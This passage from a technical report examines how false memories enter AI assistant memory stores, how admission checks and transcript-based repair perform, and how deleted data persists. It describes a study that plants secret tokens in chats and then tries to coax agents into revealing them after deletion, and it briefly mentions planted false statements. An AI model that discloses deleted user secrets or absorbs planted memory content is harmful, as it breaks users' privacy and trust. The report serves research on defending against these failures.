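which has the same sign as before. An agent that follows the majority would have the same tipping point, and it could now overwrite the last correct record. Once every record is false, b is zero and the formula gives a steady level of 100%. To keep b above zero, correct information has to keep reaching the store from elsewhere, such as from the user or from the results of new tasks.

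An append-only store at least keeps the correct record. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and had four models answer from eight records drawn at random. A single draw led to the right answer only 13% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. With eight draws per fact, the models gave the right answer at least once for 63% to 75% of the facts.

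## What checks before storage can and cannot prevent

An append-only store keeps every false record it receives, so it helps to stop false records before storage. The admission checks below test whether the conversation supports a candidate record or whether a lesson is correct, which Claude's default rule on health does not do.

### How an admission check works

The most direct check compares the candidate with the conversation it came from. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes one procedure:

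1. The software finds the message that seems most relevant to the candidate.
2. An inference test decides whether the candidate follows from that message, contradicts it or does neither.
3. If the candidate follows, the system keeps it. If not, a language model splits it into single facts, and the system tests each one against the same message.
4. A language model corrects or discards the facts that fail, and the system puts the remaining facts back together.

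Splitting a record into separate claims saves the valid part when another part is wrong. If a record says "The father is moving to Lisbon in March with a budget of €1,200 a month" and the budget was invented, the check would keep the move and drop the budget.

Checking a candidate record against only one message can reject correct records and accept misleading ones. The message "I'll fly over every month if my boss lets me work from there" doesn't mention Lisbon, so a correct record about visits to Lisbon could fail. The misleading record "The father accepted a flat in Alfama" could pass because part of one message supports it.

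A check before storage should catch made-up details more easily than exaggerated ones, which Ha and colleagues classify separately. If nobody mentioned a job, the check will find no support for "User is a senior PM at Google." But if the user wrote, "I've been stressed at work lately," and the writer model stored that the user has an anxiety disorder, the check will find a related message and have to judge how far the record goes beyond it.

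A system can also require the writer to attach a quotation or a pointer to the message it used. Ordinary software can confirm with very little computation that the quotation is real, but not that it supports the record. For example, the quotation "Moving to Lisbon in March" would pass this check even if the writer attached it to a record about the wrong person.

Another method is to have the writer summarise the same conversation several times and keep only the details that appear in most versions. An invented budget might be €1,200 in one version, €900 in another and missing from a third, so the method would discard it. But it would keep a misreading that the writer repeats every time, and would also discard a true detail that appears in only a few versions.

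Other systems score each candidate for reliability and store it if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more false records but also rejects more true ones.

An agent can test some lessons by running them. To test "Run the database migration before the tests, or the tests will fail", it could reset the project and run the tests both with and without the migration. The lesson is well supported only if the tests pass with the migration and fail without it. The strict selection that helped Xiong and colleagues' agents also used real outcomes, but it checked past attempts rather than the advice drawn from them. An agent cannot test a record of what the user's sister eats by running it.

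### What one check does to a thousand records

Suppose a memory system generates 1,000 candidate records, 50 of them false. A check catches 80% of the false records and wrongly rejects 4% of the true ones. It removes 40 false records and 38 true ones, leaving 10 false and 912 true. The false share falls from 5% to 1.1%.

In general, if a fraction p of candidates are false, and the check rejects a fraction d of the false ones and r of the true ones, the false share of the store becomes

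p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − r) ].

In this example, the check loses nearly one true record for each false one it stops. The same check is harder to justify with a better writer. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were false, it would stop 8 of them and lose about 40 true records, or five for each false one it stops.

The calculation also assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch each false record. If the checker is the same model as the writer, it may misread the same sentences. Suppose that 30 of the 50 false records come from misreadings that the checker shares. It catches none of these and 80% of the other 20, so 34 false records reach the store. The table adds a second check, and a record is stored only if both checks approve it.

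| Check | True records stored | False records stored | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| One, no shared misreadings | 912 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 876 | 2 | 0.2% |
| One, sharing 30 misreadings | 912 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Two, both sharing the 30 misreadings | 876 | 31 | 3.4% |

With shared misreadings, the second check costs another 36 true records and stops only three more false ones.

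In *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, Amazon Web Services warns developers not to rely on the model's own statement of how certain it is, and recommends a second model call to judge the output against the original context. A second call to the same model would meet that recommendation but could repeat the first call's misreadings.

### How often models reject unsupported memories

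A catch rate of 80% is optimistic for the errors that writer models make in practice. Liu and Zhao also tested three models as checkers of memories from LoCoMo and HaluMem. The conversations did not support 78 of the 391 memories with a settled label, and the checkers approved 59% to 89% of those 78, depending on the model and the method.

Qwen3-30B, for example, approved 84.6% of unsupported memories when it was given only the passages that the writer cited. The figure fell to 80.8% when it was also given up to 12 other passages from earlier in the conversation. It fell to 76.9% when the model also checked each claim, relation and qualification in the memory, although a sample of 78 is too small to rule out chance. The model approved about 90% of supported memories in all three cases.

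With the most detailed check, Qwen would have stopped about 18 unsupported memories and thrown away about 29 supported ones. The share of unsupported memories would have fallen only from 20% to 17%.

The extra passages did help the checkers keep valid memories. When the citations alone seemed insufficient, searching more of the earlier conversation turned up support about 60% of the time. Another checker, Gemma-4-31B, kept 58.0% of these memories when given only the citations and 95.5% when given more of the conversation. A system that requires a citation for each memory should therefore treat a weak citation as a reason to search further, not as proof that the memory is false.

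More evidence can also make a false combination of true facts look convincing. The record "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job and the link between them. A checker that finds the move in one chat and the job in another may approve the record even if the user moved to be near family. Making the checker verify more details doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu and Zhao found that it then sometimes rejected valid memories even when every added detail was true.

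Two models assigned the reference labels, with a separate step to settle disagreements. Some labels may be wrong, especially where the difference between a fair inference and an exaggeration is small.

### Scoring each fact five times

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, tested a check that asks a model five times how strongly a source text supports a candidate. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1, and the system stores the candidate if

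(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5 ≥ 0.7.

Despite the name, it samples the checker repeatedly, not the writer.

On a synthetic test with equal numbers of true and false facts, the check reduced the share of false facts in the store from 50% to 1.2% without rejecting any true ones. The test used five short texts, such as a recipe and a spacecraft log. The false versions changed a number or a name, replaced "is" with "is not", or added "which is incorrect" at the end. Zhang and Li treat the result as an upper limit.

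They also made two tests from real conversations, using LoCoMo and a collection called Multi-Session Chat. For each chosen fact, they wrote a false version with one detail changed, such as Germany instead of Sweden, and turned both versions into chat messages. They had already stored the correct facts in memory, where the checker looked for support. The table gives the number of facts that passed, calculated from the published rates.

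| Checker | LoCoMo: true facts (of 50) | LoCoMo: false facts (of 50) | Multi-Session Chat: true facts (of 41) | Multi-Session Chat: false facts (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 |

Qwen rejected 42% of the true facts on LoCoMo and approved more than half of the false ones on Multi-Session Chat. Some of those approvals were reasonable. In one case, the false version changed the date of a dance class, but the writer extracted only that two people had attended a class. Memory often supported the rejected true facts only indirectly.

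These two tests measure agreement with existing memory more than fidelity to the conversation. The false statements appeared in the messages, so a check that compared records only with those messages would probably have accepted them. Because the correct facts were already in memory, the tests also couldn't show whether blocking false ones improved answers. On the original LoCoMo conversations, which had no added false facts, the check barely changed the quality of Qwen's answers (0.267 compared with 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1).

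Averaging several scores per fact made little difference, and it can't remove an error that the model makes every time. On the synthetic test, with a threshold that rose as memory filled, the false share with Qwen was 6.9% with one score per fact and 5.6% with ten. With Llama 3.3, it stayed at 0.2%.

### When the score measures usefulness

A reliability score can lose its effect when a system combines it with other scores. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one that studied rewritten lessons), describes a system called A-MAC that gives each candidate memory a weighted average of five scores. These estimate how useful the memory will be, how well the conversation supports it, how much it differs from memories already stored, how recent it is, and whether it is a lasting type of information, such as a preference.

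Because A-MAC averages its scores, high scores elsewhere can make up for a complete lack of support. If all five scores had equal weight, a false record of an allergy that scored 0 for support and 0.7 on the other four would average 0.56, just above A-MAC's threshold of 0.55. A developer who wants to keep out false records would do better to set a separate minimum for support.

A-MAC measures support with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a candidate record and a message share in the same order. For the message "My dad is moving to Lisbon in March and I'm helping him find a flat," the false record "The user is moving to Lisbon in March" scores 0.52. The correct record, "The user's father is moving to Lisbon in March", scores only 0.50 because it shares the same six words with the message but is one word longer.

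On 225 test candidates from LoCoMo, A-MAC reached an F1 score of 0.583, compared with 0.541 for the best earlier system. The labels marked which candidates were worth storing, not which were true, so this result is weak evidence of how well A-MAC prevents false memories. Storing every candidate would have scored 0.529 on the data used to choose the threshold. Removing the support score lowered A-MAC's F1 by only 0.015, while removing the score for type of information lowered it by 0.107.

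The published results also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.482 on personal conversations (127 candidates) and 0.338 on professional ones (98 candidates). These two groups make up the whole test set, so the overall score should lie between theirs, but it is reported as 0.583.

### Having other models review a lesson

When an agent stores a lesson from a task, the checker can read the log of what happened. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores it as advice for itself. For example, an agent tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to try them in a different order.

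In a method called Execute–Distill–Verify, two different models each attempt a task twice, and a third model compares the four logs and writes candidate lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, without running the task again to test it, and the system stores the lesson only if both approve.

Human annotators labelled a set of candidate lessons as correct or incorrect, and 80% were correct.

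| Who must approve | Incorrect lessons rejected | Correct lessons kept | Stored lessons that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B | 68% | 88% | 91.7% |
| Both | 88% | 82% | 96.5% |

If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss an incorrect lesson 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the time. The actual figure was 12%, so these two models seem to have had few blind spots in common. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons, so it is hard to tell how precise this comparison is.

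The effect on the agent's work was smaller. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, the agent completed 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with reviewed ones. The lessons came from these same tasks, though the whole method also helped on tasks the models had not seen.

A wrong lesson did more harm when the agent retrieved it. Zhu and colleagues selected new tasks in which the agent retrieved a wrong lesson and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the wrong lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. With the lesson removed, it repeated the error in 30% and succeeded in 55%. With the lesson corrected, the figures were 20% and 65%. The lesson was only part of the cause, since the error still occurred without it.

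### Checking new notes against old ones

Chen and colleagues, who had models answer the same question 150 times from a growing store, also tested four ways of keeping that store correct. They ran each test with five models and three invented facts, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. The stores they wanted to repair began with nine false records out of ten.

One test varied when the store received verified information. At 15 of the 150 steps, the software added the true answer. The store ended mostly false in 20% of runs when these steps came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without any. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a test with 220 runs per schedule. The benefit of verifying early was smaller than Chen and colleagues had predicted.

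Early verification helps because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, reduces the false share from 90% to 36% before the model writes anything. If the store has grown to 145 records, the same 15 reduce the false share by only about a tenth, for example from 98% to 89%.

The second test used a consistency gate, which admitted a new record to the store only if it agreed with most of the records already there. The gate helped or made no difference when most records were true. When most were false, it rejected the correct answers and let in the false ones, and every model ended with a store about 99% false.

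They also gave the model a slot containing its own previous answer, without using more text. This seemed to help in mostly true stores, but it missed their target for one of the three facts. In mostly false stores it had no consistent effect.

The last test labelled records with their source. The labels did no harm in mostly true stores, but they did not make mostly false ones reliable. They helped only when the source indicated whether a record was true. In a store that starts with nine false records out of ten, records from outside the model are no more trustworthy than those it wrote itself.

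A check against the transcript might still work despite these results. The gate compared each record with a store that the model kept adding to, so the standard got worse as false records accumulated. The transcript doesn't change when the store fills with errors, so a correct record can pass even if every stored record contradicts it. Chen and colleagues also say their result may not apply to more elaborate checks, including A-MAC and the one Ha and colleagues designed.

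However, the warning applies to any check that uses existing memories as evidence, as Zhang and Li's checker did in the tests based on real conversations. The checker had the correct facts to compare with, but if its memory had contained the false versions, it would probably have rejected the true ones.

A transcript check can have the same problem if it counts the assistant's mention of the false allergy as support. The check has to record who made each statement and accept only the user's words or another independent source as evidence about the user.

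### What a perfect check would miss

A check that always identified records unsupported by the user's words would stop every false memory from being stored, but the assistant could still give wrong answers.

If a user writes that their sister is allergic to peanuts when she is allergic to sesame, an accurate record contains the same mistake, and the check would pass it. The check would also pass an accurate record of a false statement that someone planted.

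A true record can also become outdated. "The user's sister lives in Leeds" may pass the check in March and become false in May when she moves. The check runs only once, and repeating it against the March transcript would not catch the error because the record still matches that transcript.

The check also can't find what the writer left out, because it sees only the candidates that the writer proposed. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, states this limit in a prompt for checking merged records, which calls the task "a hallucination check, not a completeness check". Finding omissions requires a separate list of what the system should have stored, such as the reference memories that Chen and colleagues wrote for HaluMem.

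Later rewriting can turn accurate records into a false one. "The user's sister can't eat peanuts" and "The user asked for a lunch without peanuts" could both pass a check before storage, and a model might then merge them into "The user and their sister can't eat peanuts." The system would have to check the merged version too. *MEMOIR* uses a prompt to check merged text against the records it came from, but this would miss any error already in those records.

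A check before storage cannot prevent errors that arise later, when a model uses the stored records. A model can write a misleading search hint from accurate records, and if the system discards the hint after one question, the check never examines it. The answering model can also misread a correct record. The check can then keep that mistake out of the store, but the user has already received the wrong reply.

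### The cost of checking

In Zhang and Li's tests with Qwen, a single score took about 75 milliseconds per fact and five took about 340. A faster version, which reads the probability of a "yes" from one model call, took about 28 milliseconds. It did better on the short synthetic texts but worse on LoCoMo, where 40% of the facts it stored were false, compared with 34% with five scores. A-MAC took about 2.6 seconds per candidate, nearly all of it spent estimating how useful the candidate would be.

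These times add up when the writer stores many records. In the shorter version of HaluMem, Supermemory stored 22,551 records for 20 users. Checking them one after another would take about two hours at 340 milliseconds each and nearly 17 hours at A-MAC's speed. Systems can run checks in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the total computation. Reading more of the transcript for each candidate, as Liu and Zhao's results suggest, would increase it.

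A check can run in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait for it before getting a reply. The delay matters more when a system saves records during a chat for use in the next one. If the check hasn't finished by then, the next chat may start with outdated information, such as an old deadline.

Reviewing agents' lessons can take little computation compared with producing them. Execute–Distill–Verify used 85% more text to build its memory than an agent that reflected on a single attempt, mostly because it ran each task four times and compared the logs. Adding the review increased the total by only about 6%.

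Lost true memories are harder to price. If storing a false record costs H on average and losing a true one costs V, the check is worth using, before counting computation, when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × r × V.

If 50 of 1,000 candidates are false, the earlier check is worth using when storing a false record does at least about as much harm as losing a true one. If only 10 are false, storing a false record has to do at least about five times as much harm as losing a true one.

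The harm from each error also varies from record to record. For a user's taste in films, either error is a minor nuisance. For the sister's peanut allergy, losing a true record could be far worse than storing a false one. AWS recommends higher thresholds for safety-critical uses, but for such a record a higher threshold could make the assistant more dangerous. When a check is inconclusive, the system could ask the user to confirm the record, or keep the original message where a later search can find it.

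## How a false memory can be found and removed after storage

If the system keeps the original message, a model can also repair a stored record by rewriting it from what the user said.

### Going back to the transcript

A repair would work like this:

1. The system keeps the transcript unchanged and links each new record to the passage it came from.
2. When there is reason to doubt a record, a model reads the passage and the messages around it.
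3. The model writes the record again without seeing the old version.
4. The system replaces the old record and looks for others that drew on it.

Hiding the old version should prevent the anchoring that Zhang and colleagues found when models were shown their earlier lessons. The surrounding messages matter because a link may lead to only part of the relevant conversation, such as the father accepting the flat in Alfama. A different model should do the repair, since the model that wrote the memory might make the same mistake again.

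Rereading the transcript for every record would take too much computation, so the system needs a rule for when to reread. It could reread before an action where a mistake would have serious consequences, or when two records conflict. Looking for conflicts would miss the peanut error, because "The user is allergic to peanuts" and "The user's sister can't eat peanuts" can both be true.

### A memory that keeps summaries and originals

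*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a memory system that goes back to the transcript when its summaries are not enough. TierMem saves conversations in pages of about 1,000 tokens and never changes them. A model writes short summaries of each page, and the software links each summary to its page.

When a question arrives, the system retrieves summaries first. A small model called the router checks whether they contain enough to answer. If they don't, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the other pages for up to three rounds.

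To train the router, the researchers had the system answer each question twice, once from the summaries and once from the original pages. If only the answer from the pages was right, the router should have opened them. Further training rewarded correct answers and penalised opening pages unnecessarily.

| What the system reads | LoCoMo: correct | LoCoMo: input tokens | LoCoMo: seconds | LongMemEval: correct | LongMemEval: input tokens | LongMemEval: seconds |
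|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 | 67.8% | 380 | 5.4 |
| Pages when the router chooses | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 | 75.2% | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| Pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 | 80.8% | 7,298 | 13.6 |

The paper's headline saving of 54.1% of input tokens on LoCoMo excludes the tokens that the router processes. The saving falls to 46% when these are included, as they are in the table. On LongMemEval, the saving is 33%, and TierMem recovers only a little over half of the accuracy lost by relying on summaries.

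The router opened the pages for 39% of LoCoMo questions, including 72% of those that needed them. On questions where the system opened the pages, the links also raised accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 77.5% for a keyword search of all the pages.

All these figures concern details that the summaries left out. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether TierMem corrects false summaries, and the router would probably miss many of them because it checks only whether the summaries are sufficient to answer the question. If a user asks, "Is there anything I shouldn't eat?", the false allergy record provides a complete answer, so nothing would prompt the router to open the page that disproves it. Zhu and colleagues claim that the links "prevent hallucinations", but a link only makes it possible to check a summary. A developer could require the system to open the page for any record about health or money,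 but it would then have to read more pages.

TierMem can also save what it finds in the pages as new summaries. When the researchers ran the same 1,540 questions three times and added new findings between rounds, the number answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245. Average token use fell by 39%, and accuracy hardly changed. Real users rarely repeat all their questions, so their token use would fall less. A model that misread a page would store its mistake as a verified finding.

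### How well systems notice a wrong record

A system that rereads the transcript only when it finds a conflict must be able to detect conflicts. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 invented users, each with about 52 sessions of conversation totalling about 204,000 tokens. In some sessions, the user reports a real change, such as a move to another city, and the system should use the new information. In others, a later statement falsely contradicts something fixed, such as a birthplace, and the system should keep the earlier information.

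The researchers questioned each system right after the session that introduced the conflict. They also asked whether anything had changed and in what order, or whether the history contained a contradiction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Current fact after a real change | Recognised the change | True fact after a false statement | Recognised the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
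| A-Mem | 36.0 | 29.1 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 20.3 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 23.6 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 34.8 | 41.7 | 6.9 |

No system recognised more than about a quarter of the contradictions. Memobase gave the true fact 42% of the time but recognised the contradiction only 7% of the time, so most of its correct answers can't have come from comparing the two statements. Only about 200 questions involved false statements, so small differences between systems mean little. One of the paper's authors works at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS.

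Finding the right record did not guarantee a right answer either. When a fact had really changed, LangMem's search returned the current fact among its top three records for 78% of questions, but only 50% of its answers were correct. The systems also did worse when the conflicting statements were further apart.

A weakness of the questions about false statements is that Tao and colleagues know which statements are true because they created the user's profile. In a real conversation, a user might give Leeds as their birthplace and then, 20 sessions later, York. The second statement might correct an earlier slip, and a system that went back to the transcript would find both. It would often do better to detect the contradiction and ask the user, but on average these systems did worst at recognising contradictions.

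In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for errors inside the answering model. They call a pattern a "false memory" when a model learns it from remembered examples and applies it where it doesn't fit. In one test, the memory held six film reviews in which every positive review had the tag "[!]". They then added the tag to a negative review to see whether the model would call it positive.

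Their method, called FAME, reads the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally before it produces an answer. It compares the state for an altered question with the state for an ordinary one:

shift = average over examples i of [ h(other examples, altered question) − h(other examples, question i) ]

where h is the hidden state. The size of the shift matters less than its direction. If the shift moves the model towards calling the tagged negative review positive, FAME flags a false memory.

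The researchers scored FAME by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false case a higher score than a sound one. Guessing scores 0.5. On a small Llama model, FAME scored between 0.76 and 0.97. The model's confidence in its answers scored only between 0.50 and 0.68, so a confident answer is weak evidence that the memory behind it fits the question. On more realistic problems in maths, coding and reasoning, FAME scored between 0.72 and 0.86.

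This method would be hard to use on a personal memory store. Only the developer of a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read its hidden states. Someone also has to write the altered questions and know how the model should respond. To test the allergy record this way, they would already have to suspect it was wrong.

### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting the false record may not remove the error, because a model may already have used the record to write the summary "The user avoids nuts" and the profile entry "Diet: no peanuts". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes this as a general problem, in which deleting a fact leaves behind the summaries, embeddings and further facts derived from it.

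*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information remains after it is deleted from memory. The study was about privacy, so the researchers planted secrets rather than false claims. They added sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829" to users' messages in LongMemEval, let the system write its memory, deleted the secret, and tried to get the agent to reveal it.

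They compared five levels of deletion. The results are for Gemma 3 12B with a memory that stored key facts from each session.

| Deletion | What the system does | Secrets still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves everything in place | 21% |
| Original only | Removes the secret from the original text | 21% |
| Original and new summaries | Also rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned text | 0% |
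| Full purge | Removes the secret from every layer and recomputes the embeddings | 0% |
| Redaction | Replaces the secret with a marker in every layer and recomputes the embeddings | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no difference, because every secret that had reached the extracted facts remained there. GPT-4o-mini gave a similar result, with 22% still recoverable. The deletion test used only 50 sets of conversations.

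These results are only an analogy for false memories, and probably an optimistic one. Software can find every copy of XQ7-VIOLET-3829 by searching for the exact characters, but a search for "allergic" would miss "The user buys sunflower seed spread". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exact-match test would miss a paraphrase.

Unlike removing a secret, where the user wants the original message deleted, correcting the allergy record requires keeping the message about the sister. A full purge of everything about peanuts would destroy this evidence for the correct version. The third level is the closest to a repair because it rewrites the summaries from the source. It would still have to exclude the assistant's own remarks about the user's allergy, or the writer model could pick up the error again.

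To find paraphrased copies, the system could record which older records a model read when it wrote each new one, then follow those links from the allergy record to the summary and the profile. The shopping record is harder to trace because it came from an accurate log of an order. The system would find it only if it had also recorded that the agent read the allergy record before placing that order. If an agent reads ten records before every action, though, these links would multiply quickly, and correcting one record could cast doubt on much of the store.

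### What users can see and correct

A user may be the only person who knows that a record is wrong. In ChatGPT, a user can see a list of sources behind a personalised reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email, though OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* warns that the list may be incomplete. Depending on the source, the user may be able to open, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant. Users can also edit the memory summary, or tell ChatGPT that something it remembers is wrong or out of date.

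A correction in chat could replace the old record or add a second one without removing the first. The correction should reach Claude's stored memory, since Claude updates its topics during the conversation. OpenAI says users can correct remembered information by telling ChatGPT, which implies a lasting change. A user can check by opening the summary afterwards and asking about the subject in a new chat. Judging by its name, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option controls what appears in replies, so a user who wants to remove an error would need to correct or delete the memory itself.

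Gemini users can edit their memory summary where Google has released it. Correcting Gemini in chat seems less dependable, because Google's own list of faults includes the steakhouse recommendation.

Deleting the chat where the error began may not help to find or remove the false memory. Under ChatGPT's original memory feature, users had to delete the memory separately, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Claude also keeps memories after users delete the source chat. Deleting the chat can therefore remove the evidence against a false memory while leaving the memory in place.

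Relying on users to maintain saved memories has already worked poorly. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that the older saved memories depended on manual updates and often became stale. Memories could also clash, as in "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

Users also can't correct stored memories that they can't see. In June and July 2026, for *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created free accounts for two invented people, each with 83 personal details such as a medical condition or a recent move. They mentioned these details in ordinary chats, deleted the chats but kept the memory, and compared what the settings showed with what each assistant revealed. They then deleted the memory, waited 48 hours and asked the assistants again.

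| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details stored, out of 83 | 67 | 26 | 28 |
| Details visible to the user | 33 | 21 | 0 |
| Direct questions that revealed a detail, memory kept | 35.0% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| The same, after deleting the memory | 26.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

ChatGPT's settings showed about half of what it had stored. When the researchers asked what it remembered about them, it listed 26 details, but asking about one detail at a time revealed 59. Someone who suspects a false allergy record is therefore more likely to find it by asking specifically about allergies.

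Some of ChatGPT's correct answers after deletion may have been lucky guesses, especially for details with few possible values, such as gender. The researchers chose unusual values to limit this, and ChatGPT still revealed specific events such as an estrangement from parents. On the other accounts, which the researchers had trained with pasted text containing words such as "remember", Gemini and Claude also revealed some details after deletion, in response to 7.9% and 5.0% of direct questions respectively.

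Jarin and colleagues tested true details, so they did not measure how many false ones remain hidden. Their results also predate Gemini's editable summary, and OpenAI was introducing ChatGPT's new memory system as the audit began.

### The cost of keeping transcripts

Storage space is the smallest obstacle to keeping transcripts for repairing false memories. Exchanging 5,000 words a day with an assistant produces about 11 megabytes of plain text a year, and many products already keep chats so that users can reread them. Reading the text takes more computation than storing it, as TierMem's results show, but a system can avoid most of that computation by checking transcripts only for doubtful or important records.

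Privacy is a stronger objection. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma revealed 73% of the planted secrets when its memory held the original messages and 29% when it held extracted facts. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. For an assistant that searches everything it keeps, extracting facts therefore removes a lot of private information while making the assistant only slightly less useful.

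A system can reduce this risk by keeping the transcripts out of ordinary searches and opening them only to check a record. That makes it harder to extract secrets by chatting with the assistant, but a data breach could still expose the transcripts on the company's servers. If a user asks to delete a chat, the company should delete the transcript, but it can then no longer use it to check any records it keeps from that chat. Deleting those records as well would be safer, unless another conversation supports them.

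Keeping only the linked passages would expose less, but it could preserve the father's acceptance of the flat and lose his refusal. Another compromise is to delete transcripts after a fixed period, such as a year. The system could first show the user the important records that depend on them, such as allergies, and ask whether those records are right.
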